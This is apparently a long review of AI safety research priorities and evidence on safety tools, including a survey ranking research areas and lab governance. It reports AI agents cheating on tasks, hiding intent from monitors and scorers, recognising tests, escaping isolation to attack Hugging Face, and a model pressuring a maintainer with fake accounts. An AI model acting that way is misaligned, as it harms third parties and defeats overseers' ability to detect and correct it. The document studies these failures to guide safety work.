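| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
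| 4 | Tools that watch what AI agents do | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities that earlier tests missed | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Evaluations for groups of agents | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Security where several agents interact | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
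| 10 | Handling clashes between people's values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten areas as work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. The top area, forecasting, has a similar purpose, since a lab that knows what its next model will be able to do can prepare safeguards before training it. Most of the list would help people notice danger, which someone would still have to act on, and much less of it would make a model safe.

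Every area in the multi-agent category finished in the top 30. Unexpected behaviour when agents interact came 11th, collusion between agents came 17th, and instability in large networks of agents came 18th.

The three lowest scores went to theoretical studies of why deep learning works, such as the geometry of the error that training tries to reduce (4.67). Within interpretability, checking whether methods are reliable scored 17.50 and ranked 13th, while studying individual features and circuits inside a model scored 10.86 and ranked 60th. These specialists apparently saw more value in testing existing methods than in producing more findings.

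### How far to trust the scores

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with people whose papers they had used as examples for each area. Later they invited 45 more people for categories that had attracted few replies. 53 took part, again about 10%. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only five per area.

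Six of the top ten areas have four or fewer ratings, so one person can greatly change an area's rank. Three people rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. Their average was 4.67, so two chose 5 and one chose 4. If one of the three had rated importance a point lower, and one had rated tractability a point lower, the score would have been 17.33 and the area would have ranked 14th instead of second.

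More ratings make the scores more precise, but not enough to settle the order. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, the most for any area, and they largely agreed. Even so, their answers give a rough 95% range of 17 to 20 for its score, and every area from fourth to sixteenth place falls within that range. The ratings do support placing the top ten areas above the bottom ten, which all scored 9 or less. A one-point gap is not a good reason to move money from the fifth area to the third.

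Different people also rated different areas. Respondents rated a category's areas together, so the same six or seven people probably produced all the multi-agent scores, and if they were generous, they could have raised the scores of the whole category. Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. But favouritism can't explain all the scores, because the people who rated deep learning theory so low had chosen that category as their own field.

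The ratings being multiplied measure how strongly respondents agree, not how much harm an area could prevent, so two areas can both earn a 5 for importance even if one would save a thousand times as many lives. The scale also starts at 1, so an area rated 5 for importance scores 5 out of 25 even if every respondent strongly disagrees that the money would help.

Another 29 areas have no rank because O'Brien and colleagues left out any with fewer than three ratings for either question. These include everything under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Being left out doesn't mean an area is less valuable. One of the unranked areas is methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. In a 2026 study by MIT researchers, reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5% of a panel of 272 experts put the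 centralisation of power among their top three concerns. Of 24 risks, only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of them. The panel was ranking risks rather than research, though, and there may be no research project that would do much to reduce a serious risk.

### Important work that $10 million cannot finish

O'Brien and colleagues also looked for areas that respondents considered important but doubted $10 million could advance. Their summary counts eight and their table lists nine, one of which is also in the top 15:

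| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Encrypting and storing weights safely | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
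| Running models in sealed computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Most of these are security engineering. Only two areas in the survey scored higher for importance than access control, yet it ranked 44th. If respondents had considered a grant of $100 million over five years and raised its tractability from 2.75 to 4, its score would have been 19, enough for sixth place. Its low rank therefore reflects the size of the hypothetical grant as much as the merit of the work. O'Brien and colleagues chose the survey's grant size because many funders could afford it, and they recommend larger, coordinated security programmes over two to five years.

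Labs have some reason to pay for security themselves, since a model's weights are the company's most valuable property, but they have less reason to protect everyone else from what a thief does with stolen weights.

The budget also counts against safety by design. Respondents rated verifiable architectures, AI systems built so that people can prove things about them, 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, for a combined score of 13.06 and 45th place. But the 12 people who rated this area disagreed more than the raters of any other, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for tractability on a five-point scale. Some thought the approach could work, while others thought it was close to hopeless. The British programme on safety by design has a budget several times the survey's $10 million, so a low score at the smaller sum is weak evidence against it.

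### Why a promising area may not be neglected

Suppose two areas both score 4 for importance and 4 for tractability, giving each a promise score of 16. Over the next two years, other funders will spend $5 million on the first and $200 million on the second. An extra $10 million would triple the first area's budget but increase the second's by 5%. If each doubling of an area's budget yields about the same amount of progress, the money would do more than 20 times as much good in the first area.

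Respondents could have allowed for this, because the tractability question asks about *additional* money, and someone who knew an area was already crowded should have given it a lower mark. But O'Brien and colleagues did not tell respondents how much each area already received, and the labs' own spending is mostly secret. Even with that information, respondents could not have expressed a twentyfold difference on a five-point scale.

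AI labs have commercial reasons to work on the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, because they want to know what a model will be able to do before paying for a large training run. Charities also fund some of this work, including forecasting by Epoch AI. One respondent worried that the research would help people build more capable models, which might cancel out the benefit to safety, and suggested giving independent researchers and universities access to the newest models.

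The case for outside funding is clearer for tests that look for hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do, to meet regulatory standards. A company with that incentive is unlikely to assign its best people to work that could prove its claims wrong, although Anthropic has published some research on the subject.

### What the Singapore Consensus adds

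The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more than a year newer than the survey, which closed in March 2025, and has many more authors. Its steering committee included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao, and its contributors included people who worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and several governments. The lead writers revised the 2025 edition, sent drafts to the committee and everyone at the May 2026 meeting, and rewrote the text over several rounds to keep the points most people agreed on.

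Casper and Mindermann name three kinds of research that the past year has made critical:

- Preventing and surviving misuse, which has grown sharply. New models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.
- Protecting open-weight models, which they put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
- Evaluating and controlling models that can undermine oversight, including checks on the AI systems that labs now use to supervise other AI systems.

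Much of this matches the survey, which also favours harder cyber and biological evaluations, monitoring of agents, and work on groups of agents. According to a companion report on agents, practices for multi-agent systems are among the least mature. The agreement with the survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because both projects drew on much of the same literature and on people from many of the same circles.

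Experts disagree about how much to prioritize removing dangerous knowledge from models. Casper and Mindermann make it a priority to find "unlearning" methods that people cannot easily reverse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. In the survey, the area that includes unlearning got 3 for importance and 3 for tractability, ranking 67th of 76. Only four or five people rated it, and they did so when open-weight models were less capable. The newer judgement probably deserves more weight, although believing that a tool is needed doesn't mean believing that researchers can build it.

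The Consensus also covers subjects that the survey excluded or failed to rank, such as screening DNA orders so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues had limited themselves to technical work on models and their immediate surroundings.

But funders cannot use a consensus document to decide what to leave out. Under biological security, Casper and Mindermann list DNA screening, unlearning, filters for training data and studies of how much AI helps an attacker, with no scores or costs. More than 100 people can accept such a list because it doesn't rank anyone's subject below another. The drafting process also favours work that rivals are willing to share. Casper and Mindermann highlight research with little competitive value and compare it to cooperation between Boeing and Airbus on aviation safety. This is a good way to find projects that companies could do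 together, but a project that embarrasses one of them may be both more neglected and harder to agree on.

### Six areas compared

The table below compares the specialists' scores with the number of papers at the three main machine learning conferences and with Delaney and colleagues' 2024 ratings of labs' incentives. Those ratings cover reputation and regulation as well as usefulness, so they measure more than commercial co-benefit. Their study and the survey came from the same think tank.

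| Area | Promise score (rank of 76) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Commercial co-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 20.22 for chemical to nuclear risks (2nd), 19.13 for cyber (5th) | 55 | Strong incentive, mainly from regulators |
| Multi-agent safety | 18.35 for evaluations (7th), 18.29 for security (8th) | 45 | Mixed |
| Control | 17.00 (15th) | 9 | Weak |
| Model organisms | 15.70 (22nd) | 5 | Weak or negative in 2024, stronger since |
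| Safety by design | 13.06 for verifiable architectures (45th), 11.80 for formal verification (54th) | 27 on agent foundations, the nearest subject | Weak |
| Interpretability | 17.50 for validating methods (13th), 10.86 for features and circuits (60th) | 657 | Indirect |

Multi-agent safety and control look neglected on all three measures: specialists rate them highly, few researchers publish on them, and labs have limited reasons to fund them. The evidence is better for multi-agent safety, because about seven people rated it and the Singapore paper separately called the practice immature. Only four people rated control, and the conference classifier may have counted some control papers as monitoring. The case for multi-agent safety could weaken as labs sell more agents and have more reason to fund it themselves.

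The evidence conflicts on whether evaluations are neglected. Experts rate them highest and few conference papers cover them, but regulators ask for them and labs run them before every major release, often without writing a conference paper. Outside funders can fund independent tests, though these can also fail if models recognise them as tests.

The small number of papers on model organisms suggests that the area is neglected, but recent work at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that labs have found their own reasons to continue. The area's score is good but not outstanding, and it is one of the more reliable in the table because fourteen people rated the area.

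Safety by design has few papers and weak incentives, but specialists doubt that $10 million would advance it much. A small grant is therefore hard to justify on these figures. The 12 raters were split, and whether a large grant is justified depends on which side is right.

Interpretability has 657 papers, the most of any subject in the table, but checking which of its methods are reliable is still one of the better funding opportunities. Specialists scored that work well above research that produces more methods.

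## How well existing safety tools perform in tests and real incidents

The specialists in that survey gave most of their highest scores to tools that help people notice danger. Labs, governments and start-ups have tested many such tools, and two incidents in July 2026 showed how some of them performed in real use. Protection can fail because no suitable tool exists, because the tool fails too often, or because nobody switched it on.

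### How consistently AI agents work

Most tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks the agent completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured what this share leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which they could issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time.

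One of the team's 12 measures is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both complete 80% of their work but differ in consistency. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two. Its consistency is 1, and its user soon learns which two tasks to give to someone else. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Its consistency is only 0.36, and it completes any given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

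Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the models became much more accurate. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well when their tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents improved most clearly in calibration (how well their stated confidence matches their success rate) and in following rules. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that labs deliberately trained for both.

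They left harm out of the overall score because an average would hide it. They calculate safety as:

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity)

An agent that wipes a customer's database in one task out of a hundred, the worst possible severity, would still score 0.99.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and it predates the models that labs released in autumn 2026. Faults in a test can also look like faults in an agent. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. When the team removed those tasks, the agents' confidence looked more accurate, because errors in the answer key had caused some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

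Work on reliability also has large commercial benefits, so weak incentives alone can't explain its slow progress. Part of the reason may be that developers rarely measure reliability, since benchmarks typically report one run per task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a fairly cheap remedy, in which financial firms run each test repeatedly, set minimum scores in advance, and keep the scores separate so that a good one can't make up for a bad one.

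User complaints suggest that the problem is common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, labelling 622 as destructive actions and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so they can't show how common the problem is.

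### Training models not to cheat

Besides using human feedback, labs now train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model rewarded for passing the check can learn to pass it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

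| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

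The order near the top is uncertain. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is plausibly between 1.2% and 7.8%. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

Some developers can evidently train models that seldom cheat on this test, while others sell models that cheat most of the time, possibly because they are not using methods that already exist. Google DeepMind's results give this explanation some support. Its Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which came out six days later, so when the company released Hydrogen it probably already had whatever made Neon cheat less. Anthropic also cut its cheating rate by more than two thirds between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

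But OpenAI may know safety methods that xAI doesn't. Some methods may also work only on large, expensive models, and a developer may have sold a cheaper model knowing that it cheated more. Safety rankings also depend on what is tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Each company seems to have solved problems that its rivals haven't, so sharing safety methods would probably help all of them.

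Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended.

Even a cheating rate of 0.8%, among the lowest in the test, would mean 80 dishonest actions a day if a company's agents met 10,000 similar opportunities daily. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

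A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 study, tested 13 models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, but newer and more capable Claude models did cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models hacking challenges with explicit rules, all five broke the rules. Asked later, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

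### Screening the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The best evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory. They filtered out material relevant to biological weapons when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering didn't reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Filtering limits only what a model remembers, so it can't stop a model from using dangerous information that it receives while in use.

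OpenAI filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

Data that would give a model bad aims is harder to screen for, because no single example has to look dangerous. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test of such a safety screen. They asked Claude to write training data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

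The attacker in the experiment had unusually favorable conditions, and the result doesn't show that the same data would corrupt a full-sized commercial model. But AI systems already produce a lot of training data, so a data screen has to catch deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A developer that relies on a screen should also test the trained model.

### Tests that models recognise

Tests of ability are the more dependable kind of evaluation. A model that completes a hacking challenge can hack, but a failure is less informative because the model may be hiding its ability.

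*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated. Models score so highly that the tests no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

A more basic weakness of behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. A lab runs 100 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the chance of a clean result is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. If it recognises 95, only the other five can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of a clean result is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A safe model would produce the same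 clean result, so the lab couldn't tell the two apart.

Models have been good at recognising tests for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

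Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to follow written principles against deceiving people. Across varied tests, covert actions such as lying or quietly sabotaging work fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, one of the largest improvements reported from safety training. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement would therefore disappear in real use, though nobody could say how much.

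Anthropic warned its investors about this problem. The company can make its tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice subtler clues that it is being tested.

Tests that find no problem still have some value, especially when outsiders run them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But the models often refused to help, and a refusal gives no evidence about what a model would have done if it had taken part.

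### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could avoid this problem, since a model that behaves well for the wrong reason might still have different internal activity. Researchers record the activity of a model's artificial neurons, look for patterns that match ideas such as "this is a test", and strengthen or weaken a pattern to see what changes.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases, which an ordinary behavioural test would have missed.

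The method has also helped people find a planted fault. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the three successful teams could study the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to it. Labs rarely let independent testers see weights or training data, so this difference also matters for outside testing.

The main difficulty in interpretability is that researchers can't tell what they have overlooked. Popular techniques also don't always beat simpler ones. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a widely used way to split a model's activity into separate ideas, were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team lowered the priority of further work on them. Labs now use interpretability in some release decisions, but they can't use it to certify that a model has no hidden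 aims.

### Filters against misuse

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filters for dangerous requests and answers cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

In Gray Swan's newer results, filters also worked most of the time. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%.

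These small percentages are less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, then over 50 attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.971⁵⁰ = 77%

Real attempts to break a model's safeguards are not independent, since an approach that fails once may keep failing. A company can also close an account after several suspicious requests, and one harmful answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. But iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke at least one model's safeguards.

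Filters also fail when they aren't running. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and the platforms handled around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. The technology was fine, but nobody had checked that it covered every route to the models, so a better filter would have made no difference.

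### Monitoring what agents do

A monitor, usually another AI model, reads an agent's actions and often its written reasoning, then stops the agent or alerts a person. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating when it could read a model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. When they penalised the model for revealing an intention to cheat in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. Monitoring works best if developers do not penalise models in training for what the monitor finds.

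Anthropic now monitors its own agents on a huge scale. Its August 2026 figures show that it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000, which is roughly 21,000 blocks. At first sight, this suggests that dangerous decisions are rare and that the monitor stops them. But the block rate depends on several unknowns:

block rate = (share of dangerous decisions × share of those caught) + (share of harmless decisions × false-alarm rate)

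All of these cases would produce about the same number of blocks:

- The agents made 21,500 dangerous decisions, and the monitor caught 99% of them.
- They made 213,000 dangerous decisions, and the monitor caught 10%, so about 190,000 got through.
- They made none, and every block was a false alarm.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the monitor on known bad behaviour and count how much it misses. AISI did something similar in its study of cheating, comparing its monitor's judgements with examples people found by hand. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but still described its results as lower bounds because some cheating could have gone undetected.

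Outside reviewers can check a lab's reasoning, but they often depend on its evidence. When Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, though it disagreed with some of the arguments for that conclusion. That judgement applied to 2025 models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment poses in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

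The best argument for monitoring is that agents are still bad at evading it. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases involved an agent that both exceeded its authority and deceived people. In five of those, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent in the collection disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents "if applied".

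This advantage may not last. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Monitoring also misses some misuse until it is already causing damage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who abused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's detection therefore works at least some of the time, but the report can't include anyone the company never noticed.

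### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and used it to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

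*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within hours. They then spent days trying to hide this from the automatic scorer, because they wrongly thought it would disqualify them. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some agents tried to change records of their actions, but the investigators didn't see any alter the original transcripts.

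Several tools fell short. Training had not stopped the model from putting a high score above other people's property, and the isolation was too weak. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the company had about two months in which it could have discovered and stopped the problem. The test's poor quality probably contributed too. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed to the report's estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym were impossible to break in the intended way, and a model that can't succeed honestly has more reason to cheat.

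Outsiders cannot say exactly which safeguard failed, because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. It also excluded the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to repair it.

The investigation itself exposed a weakness in monitoring. The team had far more material than a few people could read, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been responsible for roughly 5% of the agents' activity. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model that reviewed the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed this out, citing a footnote in the full report. The team found no sign that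 the reviewer had done this deliberately, but an unintentional omission misleads people who rely on the summary just as much.

### The test at Britain's AI Security Institute

Later the same month, an AISI test also affected real people. To measure what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do, the institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. AISI found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, as quoted by Willison (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

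Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, since the test would otherwise have measured the filter instead of the model, but doing it without live monitoring was a mistake. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI has since started building real-time monitoring and finer network controls into its tests, and has searched around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

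AISI's follow-up study in October 2026 looked at why the model had attacked. When researchers replayed the situation and told the model plainly that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. Its answers in a separate conversation often described the same actions as harmful. Its training had taught it to recognise the harm but didn't reliably prevent it from causing that harm. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also described the situation as a test more often. Better training and better recognition of the test would both reduce attacks, so the replay can't show how much safer the newer models are.

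Some of Anthropic's and Meta's tests had also accidentally reached the internet. Ciaran Martin, founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these cases and the two July incidents had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored" (*AI agents went rogue again*).

Monitoring can be expensive, as OpenAI found after the break-in, but these organisations had an unusually strong reason to pay for it because they were running powerful agents in dangerous tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's changes to monitoring, containment and outside testing. METR wants every AI company to keep systematic records of such incidents and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

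### Security against hidden instructions

Isolation limits what an agent can reach. Agents also need protection from prompt injection, because most useful agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. Developers train models to ignore instructions in this material, add filters, and limit what an agent can do without a person's approval.

Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts at each target. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, iAfrica reports. The best current defences are therefore useful, but some developers' defences are much weaker.

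Tests against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a defence works. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate is more reassuring when the attackers knew about the defence and had time to study it, and when the agent has little power to cause harm if the defence fails.

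### Mathematical proof

Formal methods already work for ordinary software, where engineers can write down exactly what a program must do. AI has made the proofs easier to write. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write programs in two programming languages, Dafny and Lean, together with proofs that the programs were correct. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny and 27% in Lean. Models have become considerably better at writing proofs since then.

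Labs could use such methods to secure the software around a model, including the barriers that isolate a test environment. But a proof covers only the properties someone has specified. Nobody has precisely defined "does not help anyone make a weapon", and nobody can yet prove useful properties of this kind about a neural network as large as a frontier model. Using existing tools more carefully won't solve either problem.

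### Missing, unreliable and unused tools

The July incidents and the contractor gap suggest that failing to use existing safety tools consistently is a bigger problem than lacking new ones. That may partly reflect which failures come to light, because investigators can identify a filter that was off much more easily than a hidden aim that no tool can detect. No lab can yet establish that a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it no longer believes it is being tested. Interpretability and realistic tests can provide evidence, but neither is dependable enough to settle the question.

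| Tool | Best recent evidence | Main known failure | Routine use at labs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of reliability | Separated consistency from accuracy in 15 models (Rabanser and colleagues) | Covers only natural variation, not bad aims or attacks | Limited, since most benchmarks report one run | Underused |
| Training against cheating | Cheating in 0.8% of runs for the best model (Gray Swan) | Good behaviour may not carry over to other settings | Yes, with very uneven results | Unreliable |
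| Screening training data | Filtered models resisted relearning dangerous biology | Can miss data that looks harmless but changes a model's aims | Some, mostly for dangerous knowledge | Unreliable |
| Evaluations | Reveal dangerous abilities before release | Models recognise tests, and some tests are now too easy | Yes | Unreliable |
| Interpretability | Helped teams find a planted fault | Nobody knows what it has missed | Some, alongside other tests | Unreliable |
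| Misuse filters | Cut successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% | Weaken under repeated attempts | Yes, but Anthropic left out contractor traffic for 11 months | Unreliable, and sometimes off |
| Monitoring of agents | Could have caught every incident in METR's collection | Misses are hard to count, and AI reviewers can be too lenient | Growing, but inadequate in the July tests | Underused |
| Isolation and defences against hidden instructions | Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against the best model | Attackers adapt, and agents escaped isolation in July | Yes, with very uneven results | Unreliable |
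| Formal proof | Models can write programs with proofs of correctness | Nobody can define or prove broad safety for a large model | Not for the behaviour of whole models | Missing |

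## Company decisions in which safety staff won or lost

Safety tests and monitors protect people only if someone with authority acts on the results. At the frontier labs, safety staff mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. The companies' rules set out who can overrule whom, and a few public cases show what happened when a safety concern conflicted with a product or a training run.

### Who can stop a release

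OpenAI has published the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each new frontier model and report on what it can do and which safeguards it will have. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate.

The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the panel's members and chair. Members serve one year at a time, so leaders could quietly drop someone who objected too often. Leaders can also decide without the panel, which cannot "filibuster".

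OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that it would have the authority to delay launches. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so it relies on the people it is supposed to check for information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, allows but does not require it to ask outside experts whether its safeguards are good enough.

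Since August 2026, some OpenAI staff have also had the power to stop work directly. When the company's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This power covers training runs and tests, but not product launches.

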